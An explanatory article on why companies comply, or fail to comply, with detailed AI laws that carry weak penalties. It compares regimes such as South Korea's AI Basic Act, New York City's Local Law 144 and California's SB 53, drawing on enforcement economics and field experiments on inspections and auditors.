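# Compliance with detailed AI rules that carry weak penalties

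## What are detailed rules with weak penalties, and where does AI law use them?

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) set out in technical detail what companies must do, but the penalties for breaking them are small, vague or rarely imposed. South Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, requires companies to label AI-generated images and determine whether their products count as "high-impact", but its largest fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. New York City requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of certain hiring software, but the city agency that enforces the rule acts only on complaints. Since 2025, similar laws have also covered frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

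Some companies follow rules like these closely, some produce the required paperwork and change nothing else, and some ignore the rules. Researchers were asking why companies respond differently to regulation long before AI laws existed.

### Detailed rules and broad standards

A detailed rule, such as "do not drive faster than 50 km/h", specifies in advance what someone must do. A broad standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", sets a goal and leaves someone else, usually a regulator or a court, to judge later how it applies.

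China's rules on labelling AI-generated content are quite detailed. The accompanying national standards specify the label's format, down to the use of the letters "AI" in text or superscript, according to Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025). They also cover metadata, the machine-readable information inside the file. A broad standard might require only that viewers be able to recognise synthetic content.

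Most AI laws mix detailed rules with open-ended ones. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It also lists ten topics that a large developer's safety framework (its published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them) must address. But as Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, the law does not require any specific test, so it remains unclear how much testing is enough. SB 53 also penalises a large developer for departing from its own framework, so the developer drafts part of the rule that the state can enforce against it.

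A rule can also define a duty precisely but leave unclear who has to perform it. New York City's Local Law 144 specifies that the audit must cover race, gender and their intersection. But the law applies only to software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion, which depends on how much weight the employer gives to the software's score. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, explains that two employers could use the same program and only one would need an audit.

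### The parts of a sanction

The maximum penalty is the highest sanction that the text of a law allows. It says little by itself about what a company should expect to pay. For that, economists use the expected penalty, which is the probability of being caught and sanctioned multiplied by the size of the sanction. It helps to split the probability in two:

expected penalty = (probability of detection) × (probability of punishment once detected) × (size of the sanction)

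Suppose a law allows a fine of $1 million. The regulator detects one breach in ten and fines one in five of the companies it catches, always for the full amount. The expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.2 × $1,000,000, or $20,000, which is roughly the Korean maximum. On these invented numbers, a million-dollar fine deters no more than a $20,000 fine that every offender pays.

Delay lowers the figure further. If the company pays the fine five years after the breach and discounts future costs at 10% a year, the $20,000 is worth about $12,400 when it decides whether to comply.

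The total penalty also depends on what counts as one violation. Local Law 144 sets penalties of only $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day. The total could be higher, because the law does not specify whether a violation means a system, an applicant or a job posting.

An analysis by the research firm Omdia, reported by Cyprus Mail, found that financial penalties are the most common sanction in AI laws, but that some countries also allow services to be suspended and, in certain cases, people to be imprisoned. For a company that earns most of its revenue from one model, an order to withdraw it could cost far more than any fine. Complying can also lead to legal costs. An employer that publishes a bias audit in New York may give evidence to people who want to sue it for discrimination, and such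 a suit can cost much more than the city's penalty.

### Five AI regimes compared

A penalty can be weak because the maximum is low, because the rules are vague about what happens after a breach, or because regulators rarely apply a high maximum. The reason differs among the five regimes below.

| Regime | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Penalties possible from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
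| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yearly independent bias audit of covered hiring software, posted publicly; notice to job applicants | $1,500 per violation per day | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, acting on complaints | July 2023 |
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a transparency report by the time of release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation | State Attorney General, through a civil action | 1 January 2026 |
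| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Tell users about AI in advance; label AI output; identify high-impact AI and manage its risks | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2027 at the earliest, except in cases of serious social harm |
| China, AI labelling measures | Visible labels and metadata on synthetic content; platforms must check for them | None of their own: other laws apply | Internet, telecommunications, police and broadcasting authorities | 1 September 2025 |
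| EU AI Act, general-purpose AI models | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for models with systemic risk, also evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | AI Office of the European Commission | 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 follows California's general practice, in which a statute takes effect on the first of January after the governor signs it.

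The Chinese measures are the clearest case of a precise duty with a vague sanction. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued jointly with three other agencies, refer violations to whichever authority is competent under existing laws and regulations. A company cannot learn the penalty for a missing label from the measures alone. The authorities still penalised 13,421 accounts in one campaign, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026).

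Penalties are larger in California and the EU, and the EU's can be far larger than California's. SB 53's heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any company that can receive it. The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover, reaching €300 million for a provider with a turnover of €10 billion.

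The Act's text doesn't settle whether the AI Office will use that ceiling, so the penalties could prove strong or weak in practice. The EU's duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date on, but the AI Office had no power to enforce them for the first year, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, an August 2026 alert from the law firm WSGR, notes that the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if those fail. There is a longer record of how regulators use high maximum fines under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which has allowed fines of up to 4% of global turnover since 2018.

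### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The Korean law, which came into force on 22 January 2026, is very detailed, but its penalties are weak in almost every way. According to Shin & Kim, a Korean law firm, providers of generative or high-impact AI must give users advance notice. Generative AI providers must also label what their systems produce. Ordinary output may carry either a visible label or a machine-readable mark such as a watermark, while a deepfake needs a label that people can clearly recognise.

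Providers must also review whether their product is high-impact AI. The *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025) defines this as AI that may significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights in one of ten listed areas, including medical devices, hiring, lending and student assessment. The government can add areas by decree. A company whose product qualifies must adopt a risk management plan, a plan for explaining the AI's results, user protection measures and human supervision, and must keep the records for five years.

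The sanctions are much more limited. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* lists only three grounds for a fine: failing to give advance notice, failing to appoint a local representative (required of large foreign companies), and disobeying a corrective order. Most of the Act's duties therefore carry no fine for a first breach. If a company leaves an image unlabelled, or a provider of high-impact AI never writes a risk management plan, the ministry would first have to find the breach and issue a corrective order, and the company would owe a fine only if it ignored that order.

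The grace period weakens enforcement further, because the ministry has deferred fines for at least a year, along with most investigations. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a US government guide for exporters, gives an exception for cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. For ordinary breaches, the grace period therefore also brings the probability of detection by the ministry close to zero.

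Before the Act took effect, Min argued in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that its weakness was deliberate. Min cited the delay, the "nominal" maximum fine and the law's narrow reach. The draft decree added no new high-impact areas, and it exempted companies that only use an AI system from separate measures if the developer had already met its obligations. Min expected real oversight to come from the country's privacy law instead. The criticism of the fines is hard to dispute, but companies will not necessarily ignore the Act, and there is some sign that they have not.

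*AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), an article in a Korean technology newspaper about gaps in the law's interpretation, reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026. Of these, 212 concerned the transparency duties and 117 the test for high-impact AI. Companies that planned to disregard the law would have little reason to ask. But an enquiry doesn't show that a company complies, and the figures cover only those curious or worried enough to write.

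The questions also show that a long text can leave basic points open. The ministry's guidelines allow an invisible watermark but also require at least one spoken or written notice, which critics say makes the invisible option nearly useless. The Act itself does not distinguish between the two methods. On high-impact AI, a law professor whom 조 quotes says that reasonable people can disagree about what counts as a "significant" effect, and wants the criteria in binding law instead of ministry guidance. The government has begun to revise this guidance and aims to finish in January 2027, or by the middle of that year at the latest, according to 서울신문's *[단독] “AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The grace period could also end as early as January 2027, so some companies may face fines under criteria they have only just received.

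### Formal, substantive and symbolic compliance

Suppose a law requires a developer to test each new model, before release, for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon.

Formal compliance means producing what the rule specifies. Here, the developer publishes a test report with the required headings before the release date. Substantive compliance means changing conduct in the way the rule was meant to change it. The developer tests the version it will actually release, tries hard to draw out dangerous answers, and delays the release if the results are bad. Symbolic compliance is formal compliance that leaves conduct unchanged. The report appears on time, but the developer tested an early version with a few easy questions after management had fixed the release date, and nobody with the power to postpone the release read the results.

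The published reports in the last two cases could look nearly identical. In a fourth case, a developer might test thoroughly and act on the results but never publish the report. It would breach the reporting duty while doing what the legislators hoped for. Anyone who judged compliance from company websites would rank this developer below the one with the empty report.

### Measuring compliance

Researchers and regulators have roughly four ways to find out whether companies comply, and each captures something different.

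The easiest way to measure compliance is to look for public documents. For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators searched for the audits and notices that Local Law 144 requires from employers, and found audit reports from 18 of the 391 employers they checked. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use software the law covers, or may have decided that its software is out of scope. It may be unaware of the law or still looking for an auditor. It may have done the audit but kept it private to limit its legal risk, or posted it somewhere hard to find. Some of these are breaches and some are lawful, but investigators cannot tell which, because only the employer knows whether the law applies to it. The study calls this "null compliance". Researchers can therefore report how many employers visibly comply, but not how many fail to.

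Inspections avoid this problem if the regulator has the power to carry them out. The AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a provider that refuses. New York's agency has no power under Local Law 144 to investigate on its own initiative.

Self-reports, such as the incident reports that SB 53 requires, cover events that no inspector would see, but the company controls what it looks for and what it passes on. According to economic work cited in *Null Compliance*, firms report when reporting looks cheaper and less uncertain than withholding. A company that reports no incidents may be very safe, or it may not be looking for them.

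Independent measurement means checking the conduct or the product directly. For example, someone can generate a thousand images with a commercial tool and count how many carry the required metadata. This is probably the best evidence when a rule requires the product to have a certain property. It works less well for rules about process, since testing a model after release doesn't show whether the developer tested it before release.

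*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) is the largest attempt so far to measure compliance across AI laws. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz started with the 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, leaving out scams, misinformation and other cases that had little to do with monitoring after release. They then used automated text analysis to look for signs that companies had done what various provisions require. For 77.1% of the incidents, they found no evidence of the post-market monitoring required by Article 72 of the EU AI Act, which means tracking a system's performance while it is in use.

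The study classes these incidents as non-compliant, but the duty was not yet in force. Article 72 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the main requirements for such systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The incidents from 2020 to 2023 predate the 2024 Act. The study also seems to have applied Article 72 to all 480 incidents, whether or not the system involved would have counted as high-risk or come under EU law.

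News reports about an AI failure seldom describe the company's internal monitoring, so a keyword search will miss much of the monitoring that exists. The study puts 92.2% of the relevant incidents under the GDPR in its category for insufficient evidence, but under Article 72 it mostly counts similar missing information as non-compliance.

Mumtaz and colleagues put more weight on a different result. Of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring, 87.5% were at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders detected. They warn that the group of 24 is small and probably comes from unusually well-run organisations. More fundamentally, much of the gap follows from how they defined compliance, because one of the two signs they used to code it was how the incident came to light.

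The 77.1% is better read as a baseline for how rarely public accounts of AI failures mentioned monitoring when the EU did not yet require it. Repeating the study after December 2027 could show whether the legal duty changes that.

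## Why do firms obey when the expected fine is small?

The standard economic account of compliance treats a fine like any other business cost. It comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974), which covers all kinds of lawbreaking, from murder to tax evasion. Becker assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in some other way. Offenders can have the same motives as people who obey, but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

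Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of research on pollution rules, gives the version for firms. A firm complies if

cost of compliance ≤ (probability of a fine) × (size of the fine)

The right-hand side is the expected penalty. Compliance costs vary between firms, so an industry's compliance rate is the share of firms whose costs are no higher than the expected penalty.

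Suppose that after the grace period ends, South Korea's ministry catches one in ten of the companies that fail to tell users a product uses AI, and always imposes the full fine of about $20,000. The expected penalty is then $2,000, so companies will comply only if doing so costs no more than that. A notice on a website may well cost less. A risk management plan for a high-impact product surely costs more, and the Act sets no fine for a first breach of that requirement.

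If a firm is indifferent to risk, only the chance of being caught multiplied by the size of the fine matters. A rare large fine can therefore deter it as much as a frequent small one. Catching offenders costs the state money, while raising the fine costs almost nothing, so Becker concludes that the cheapest way to deter such firms is to catch very few and fine them enormously.

Lawmakers seldom allow fines large enough to make up for rare inspections. Many statutes cap the fine, and Heyes adds that fines have practical limits even without a cap, because huge but rare penalties look arbitrary. A firm also can't pay more than it owns, and some large companies put their riskiest activities into subsidiaries with few assets. Once a fine reaches its cap, the regulator can raise the expected penalty only by catching more violators, so the model predicts widespread violation where the cap is low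 and inspections are rare.

### The Harrington paradox

US environmental regulation in the 1980s did not seem to fit this prediction. Regulators rarely inspected firms and fined them little, yet most firms appeared to comply. Economists call this the Harrington paradox, after Harrington's 1988 paper *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, which tried to explain it.

Harrington explains this compliance by making a firm's treatment depend on its record. The regulator divides firms into two groups and inspects one much more often. A firm caught violating in the less-inspected group moves to the other, and it can return by passing an inspection. Firms in the more-inspected group therefore have two reasons to comply, because they avoid a fine and gain a chance of returning to lighter treatment. A model that treats each period separately leaves out the second reason.

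A worked example shows how strong this can be. Suppose that:

- compliance costs a firm 100 per period;
- the maximum fine is 150;
- the regulator inspects 10% of ordinary firms and 50% of listed firms each period;
- an ordinary firm caught violating goes on the list but pays no fine;
- a listed firm caught violating pays 150 and stays on the list;
- a listed firm that passes an inspection leaves the list;
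- firms use a discount factor of 0.95, so a cost of 100 in the next period counts as 95 today.

The expected fine for a listed firm is 0.5 × 150 = 75. That is less than the 100 it costs to comply, so in a single period the firm would break the rules.

Over many periods the answer changes. Take a firm that violates while it is ordinary and complies while it is listed. Call its total discounted cost U if it starts as an ordinary firm and L if it starts on the list. Then

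U = 0.95 × (0.9U + 0.1L)

L = 100 + 0.95 × (0.5U + 0.5L)

An ordinary firm pays nothing now and has a 10% chance of starting the next period on the list. A listed firm pays 100 now and has a 50% chance of getting off it. Solving the two equations gives U = 306 and L = 468. The table compares this policy with the two simpler ones.

| Policy | Discounted cost, starting as ordinary firm | Discounted cost, starting on the list |
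| --- | --- | --- |
| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Never comply | 983 | 1,500 |
| Comply only while listed | 306 | 468 |

Complying only while listed is by far the cheapest strategy. A listed firm that complies pays 25 more this period than it would expect to pay in fines, but gains a 50% chance of leaving the list. Leaving is worth about 161 (468 minus 306) from the next period on, so after discounting, the chance is worth about 77 today, roughly three times the extra 25. On these numbers, a listed firm would still comply if compliance cost as much as 320 per period, more than double the maximum fine.

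The list also produces more compliance from the same number of inspections. In each period 10% of ordinary firms join the list and 50% of listed firms leave it, so its size stays constant when a sixth of all firms are on it. The regulator then inspects a sixth of all firms per period (10% of five-sixths plus 50% of one-sixth). If it spread the same inspections evenly, every firm would face an expected fine of 150 ÷ 6 = 25, and none would comply. With the list, a sixth comply. The regulator never collects a fine, because it lists ordinary violators instead of fining them, and listed firms obey.

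A sixth is still far from "most firms". In the model, only firms on the list comply. In this example, even an ordinary firm that could comply for 1 per period would violate, because the worst that can follow is having to comply for a while later.

The regulator can get more compliance by making the list harder to leave. Suppose it releases only one in five of the listed firms that pass an inspection. Listed firms still comply, because their discounted cost of 1,208 remains below the 1,500 they would pay in fines. The list grows until it holds half of all firms, but the regulator must inspect 30% of firms per period, nearly twice as many as before. If it releases only one in ten, listed firms stop complying and pay the fines.

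So the list can explain why compliance is higher than the expected fine would suggest, but not why nearly every firm would comply. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) describe a related theory that comes somewhat closer to explaining this. If regulators classify firms early as cooperative or uncooperative, and treat the uncooperative ones harshly from then on, firms will invest in compliance at the start to be classified as cooperative. Very high compliance still needs other motives. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, mention honesty, a green reputation, and the hope that regulators will respond with stricter standards that hurt rivals. Much also depends on who in the firm makes the decision and what that person cares about.

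Cason and Gangadharan tested the model in a laboratory. Playing for real money under rules like those above, 114 students at Purdue University chose repeatedly whether to comply. In the condition closest to the worked example, compliance cost 200, the expected fine for listed players was 150, and listed players who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of leaving the list. The model predicts that everyone complies when listed and nobody does otherwise, but players complied 63% of the time when listed and 11% of the time when not.

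The list clearly worked in the predicted direction, but less sharply than predicted. The students seem to have chosen the more profitable option more often, though they did not always find it, and company managers may do the same. Cason and Gangadharan also cite field studies of US paper mills and Canadian fuel storage sites that are consistent with the model, although inspections in the Canadian study had only a small effect on later violations.

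The model depends on the regulator knowing roughly what compliance costs. Raymond's (1999) reply to Harrington points out that Harrington's results rely on firms being identical and having known costs, and may not hold otherwise. This is a problem for new AI rules because the regulator and the companies may not yet know what adequate testing costs.

### How much compliance is there to explain?

Compliance may look high despite small fines partly because of how regulators count it. According to Heyes, agencies nearly always class a polluter as compliant unless someone has shown a violation. He cites a 1979 report by the General Accounting Office, the US government's audit body, which estimated that only 3% of the sources officially in full compliance with air pollution limits really were.

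How compliant firms appear also depends heavily on the measure used. In an early White House study that Heyes reports, 65% of industrial sources violated air pollution limits, but they were in violation only 11% of the time. Someone could use these figures to argue either that most firms break the law or that firms obey it most of the time.

Nyborg and Telle (2006) made a more basic objection in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, using Norwegian enforcement data. The data at first seemed to confirm the paradox. The regulator inspected firms less than once a year and seldom fined the violators it detected, yet serious violations seemed fairly rare.

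Nyborg and Telle found a different pattern when they separated minor violations from serious ones. The regulator was lax about minor violations, which were common, and credibly threatened harsh punishment for serious ones, which were less common. This is roughly what Becker's model predicts. The puzzle of high compliance despite low fines comes from averaging the two kinds together, since the low fines are mostly for minor violations and the high compliance is mostly with the serious rules.

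Nyborg and Telle conclude that the paradox is "a hypothesis rather than an established fact". In *A dissolving paradox* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, they acknowledge that their finding may apply only to Norway. The data also can't show that the threats kept serious violations rare. A serious spill is easier for neighbours and journalists to notice than a late report, and managers may feel worse about causing one.

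Still, the distinction is useful for AI laws, which often set the same maximum penalty for trivial and serious duties. The overall compliance rate could be high because companies post the required notices but skip the expensive testing, or low because they test properly but file late.

Regulators may even tolerate minor breaches on purpose. *Regulatory dealing*, another attempt to explain the paradox, proposes that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tolerates violations in some areas to get more compliance in others. For example, a regulator might overlook a company's late paperwork if the company repairs a dangerous leak. An outsider who saw only that the late paperwork went unpunished would underestimate the pressure on the company.

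### Escalating penalties under the Clean Air Act

The EPA uses something like Harrington's list to enforce the Clean Air Act. It puts plants with especially serious or repeated violations in a category called "high priority violator", and they leave it only after resolving every outstanding violation.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, tried to measure what this system achieves. The working-paper version (2018, revised 2019) describes a Texas oil refinery that entered the category in 2011, after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. In 2012 the refinery had a small release, much like ones before the leak, and the regulator doubled the fine because the refinery was in the category. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control and left the category in 2013.

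The data cover 107,705 plants in the most polluting industries from 2007 to 2013. Scrutiny rises steeply with a plant's status:

| Status | Chance of inspection per quarter | Chance of a fine per quarter | Average fine per quarter, counting plants that paid nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In compliance | 8.5% | 0.15% | $40 |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | 2.75% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | 11.9% | $8,050 |

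By these figures, regulators fined high priority violators about four times as often as regular violators, and each fine was about three times as large. Some of the difference arises because high priority violators commit more and worse violations. To separate this from the effect of escalation itself, Blundell and colleagues modeled how plants decide when to invest in pollution control, and used those decisions to estimate how much plants would pay to avoid each kind of regulatory pressure. In the simplest version of the model, an investment was as costly to a plant as a fine of about $480,000, and three months as a high priority violator was as costly as a $10,900 fine, on top of any actual fines and inspections.

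Blundell and colleagues then simulated a system in which violators in the same region and industry, with similar expected harm from a violation, faced the same fines whatever their status. They estimate that pollution damage would rise by 164% if total fines stayed constant, and that regulators would have to collect 519% more in fines to keep the damage constant.

These large effects come from a simulation, and they depend heavily on the assumption that some plants find it much more costly than others to invest or to face regulators. When Blundell and colleagues gave all plants the same costs, removing escalation raised pollution damage by only about 21%. Plants clearly do differ, and the model that allows for this fits their repeated investments better, so the larger figure is probably nearer the truth, although its margin of error in the working paper is wide.

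Making the escalation steeper would add little, since doubling the fines for high priority violators cut pollution damage by less than 3% in the simulations. Most of the benefit seems to come from having a worse category that plants want to leave, and the existing fines already gave them enough reason to leave it.

The plants also differ from the ordinary firms in Harrington's model, which violate whenever it pays. In the Clean Air Act data, 95.6% of observations show a plant in compliance. Blundell and colleagues treat violations as partly random events, such as the refinery's valve, after which the plant decides whether to spend money on a repair. If most violations begin as accidents, a regulator needs to make sure that firms repair what goes wrong, rather than deter every firm all the time. However, the 95.6% also includes plants whose violations nobody found, and inspectors visited only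 about one in twelve of the supposedly compliant plants in a given quarter.

Among the AI laws, South Korea's weakly resembles this structure because, for most duties, a corrective order comes before a fine. But an order would work like a place on Harrington's list only if the ministry went back to check on the firm. New York City's agency could not run such a list for bias audits because it acts only on complaints.

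Keeping up the pressure is also expensive. In the worked example, the threat of a fine cost the regulator nothing because every listed firm obeyed. But Shimshack and Ward (2019) point out that in practice, frequent violators keep violating, so the regulator has to keep imposing penalties, at its own expense, to keep its threat believable. A small agency might afford this for a few firms but not for dozens.

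### What one fine does to other firms

In practice, firms have to guess their chance of being fined, and a fine on a competitor is one of the few pieces of hard evidence they get. Firms revise their guess when they see such a fine. This is the main mechanism behind general deterrence, the effect of sanctioning one firm on the conduct of other firms.

A single fine can sharply raise a company's estimate of its own risk of being fined. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its regulator is strict and fines 20% of violations, and a 90% chance that it is lax and fines 1%. The company then puts its own risk at 2.9% per violation. Now it sees the regulator fine a competitor. A strict regulator is 20 times as likely to do this as a lax one, so the company raises its estimate that the regulator is strict from 10% to 69%, and its own risk to about 14%. The penalty it expects is now nearly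 five times as high, even though the law, the maximum fine and the number of inspectors have not changed.

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, looked for this effect among 217 large pulp, paper and paperboard mills in the United States between 1988 and 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month. Just under half the mills exceeded their limits at least once, but only about 2% did so in an average month.

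The regulators recorded 423 violations but imposed only 24 fines. The fines averaged $48,000, or roughly $2,700 for each recorded violation. Under Becker's rule, a mill should not have spent more than that to avoid a violation.

Shimshack and Ward compared violations before and after fines in the same state, controlling for factors such as inspections, the season and differences between mills. They estimate that one additional fine cut the probability of a violation statewide by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this reduction came from the regulator's reputation. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier studies looked only at the fined firm, so they probably missed most of a fine's effect.

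Regulators impose fines after violations, so some of the improvement after a fine could be a return to normal following a bad period. This is unlikely to explain much, because unusually high violation rates faded within about three months, while the average fine came more than five months after the violation.

Shimshack and Ward found no sign that mills responded to fines by hiding their violations. Mills did not report significantly more violations when an inspector was present, even in the year after a fine. Employees who falsified the reports risked prison, a much stronger deterrent than the fines for pollution. The evidence rests on only 24 fines, imposed by eight of the 23 authorities in the sample, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

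The size of the fine mattered much less than its existence. A 1% larger fine reduced violations by only about 0.11%. Scholz (1997) reports a similar pattern in workplace safety, which improves after the US safety regulator imposes penalties but depends little on their size. In Becker's model, offenders respond more to the probability of a penalty than to its size only if they enjoy risk, which seems an implausible assumption for paper companies. A simpler explanation is that even a modest fine can teach other firms that the regulator is willing to act. *Motivating Management* (2005) likewise cites research showing that firms respond far more to the legal risk they perceive than to the actual likelihood of sanctions.

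The reputation effect could make small penalties more effective than their expected value suggests, at least for a while. In the mills, it fell from about 64% in the first year to 27% in the second. Firms expect regulators to change, so they give more weight to recent events, and they also learn from each violation that goes unpunished. A long grace period like South Korea's therefore delays companies in learning whether the ministry is serious about enforcement.

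Formal warnings and orders without a fine had no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on neighbouring mills. There were only 44 such actions, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the AI Office's "technical compliance dialogues" will influence companies that don't take part, unless some dialogues end in a fine that other providers hear about. Experiments with inspections, publicity and small fines test more directly which of these tools work.

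## Which changes in enforcement have been shown to change behaviour?

Comparing inspected firms with other firms is a poor way to measure what inspections achieve, because regulators send inspectors where they expect trouble. Inspected firms may have worse records than the rest even if the inspections help. Inspections can also look more effective than they are, because injury rates usually fall back after a sudden rise. A factory inspected after a bad accident will probably improve the next year anyway. Researchers can avoid both errors if chance, or something close to it, determines which firms the regulator treats differently.

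### Inspections in California and Gujarat

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. After an inspection, injuries fell by about 9% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported evidence that the decline in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

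The team counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the logs that firms must keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so recorded injuries can rise while the workplace gets safer. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled after the federal safety agency fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. The number of incidents that AI developers report under California's SB 53 could likewise rise only because developers had started to report properly.

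The study differed from the clinical trial Levine compared it to, because only the inspected firms were chosen at random. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA drew its sample, so they picked comparison firms themselves, matching them by industry, region and size. The US Department of Labor's review therefore rates the study's causal evidence as "moderate". Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which makes a large error less likely. The inspections also seem to have cost firms little. The data make a fall in employment of more than about 0.5% unlikely, but sales could have fallen by up to 8%.

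More inspections achieved much less in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator to double the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of industrial plants. These plants increased their compliance only slightly. Random assignment made the design stronger than the Californian one, so a poor choice of comparison plants is unlikely to explain the weak result.

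Duflo and colleagues think the extra inspectors mostly visited the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators than the chosen ones. Duflo and colleagues then used the experiment to model the regulator's choices. In the model's simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment didn't measure this ratio directly, so it is less certain than the finding that extra random visits did little.

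Finding the extreme violators matters because the regulator punishes them hardest, as the same researchers found in a separate study of Gujarat's auditors. Suppose an inspected plant has a 50% chance of punishment if it is far over the limit, but only a 2% chance if it is slightly over. Going from one inspection a year to two raises the yearly chance of punishment from 50% to 75% for the plant far over the limit, and from 2% to about 4% for the plant slightly over. The second plant is much more likely to be caught but still unlikely to be punished. *Inspections and emissions in India*, a 1997 World Bank working paper, also found that formal inspections did not seem to reduce emissions much, and suggested that weak enforcement and low penalties might be the reason.

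Several differences could explain why random inspections worked better in California than in Gujarat. Cal/OSHA drew its sample from dangerous industries, so it had already done some targeting. The Californian study also compared inspected firms with uninspected ones, while the Gujarat experiment added visits to an existing programme. The first visit may teach a manager much more than later ones.

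The two kinds of rule also differ in who benefits when a firm complies. Injury claims cost the Californian employers about $25,000 a year on average, so a 26% reduction was worth roughly $6,600 a year to each employer and its insurer. An employer might therefore remove a hazard that an inspector pointed out, even without a fine. In Gujarat, the benefits of cleaner air and water went largely to people other than the polluters. Many AI rules are more like the pollution rules. A company that labels its synthetic images bears the cost, while most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise be deceived. Inspections that rarely lead to a penalty will probably do little to improve compliance with such rules.

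### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Gujarat's regulator also relied on private auditors. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential have had to hire an auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The rules were detailed. Auditors needed specified degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The sanctions were harsh on paper. An inaccurate auditor could lose its certification, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity.

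Many of the audits were nevertheless close to worthless. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. For most plants, this was less than the cost of taking the required measurements, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of them. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, while Duflo and colleagues put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The regulator knew that the reports were unreliable and barely reviewed them. Many plants were therefore complying only symbolically, by filing the required report while continuing to pollute above the limit.

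The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that had to hire this kind of auditor. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers and the regulator changed the system in four ways:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- They paid auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover proper measurement and a modest profit.
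- They sent an independent technical agency to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy in these checks.

In the unchanged half, 29% of readings falsely showed compliance. The new system made such false readings 80% less likely. Auditors who worked in both halves at the same time reported more truthfully on the plants under the new system, so the improvement came from the auditors' incentives and not from a change of personnel.

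The plants' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary around their average), mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. This fits the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The maximum penalty had not changed, but a very dirty plant could no longer rely on its auditor to hide the violation.

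The main limitation of the experiment is that it tested the changes together. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence from outside the randomised comparison that linking pay to accuracy helped, but they cannot say how much the other changes contributed. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

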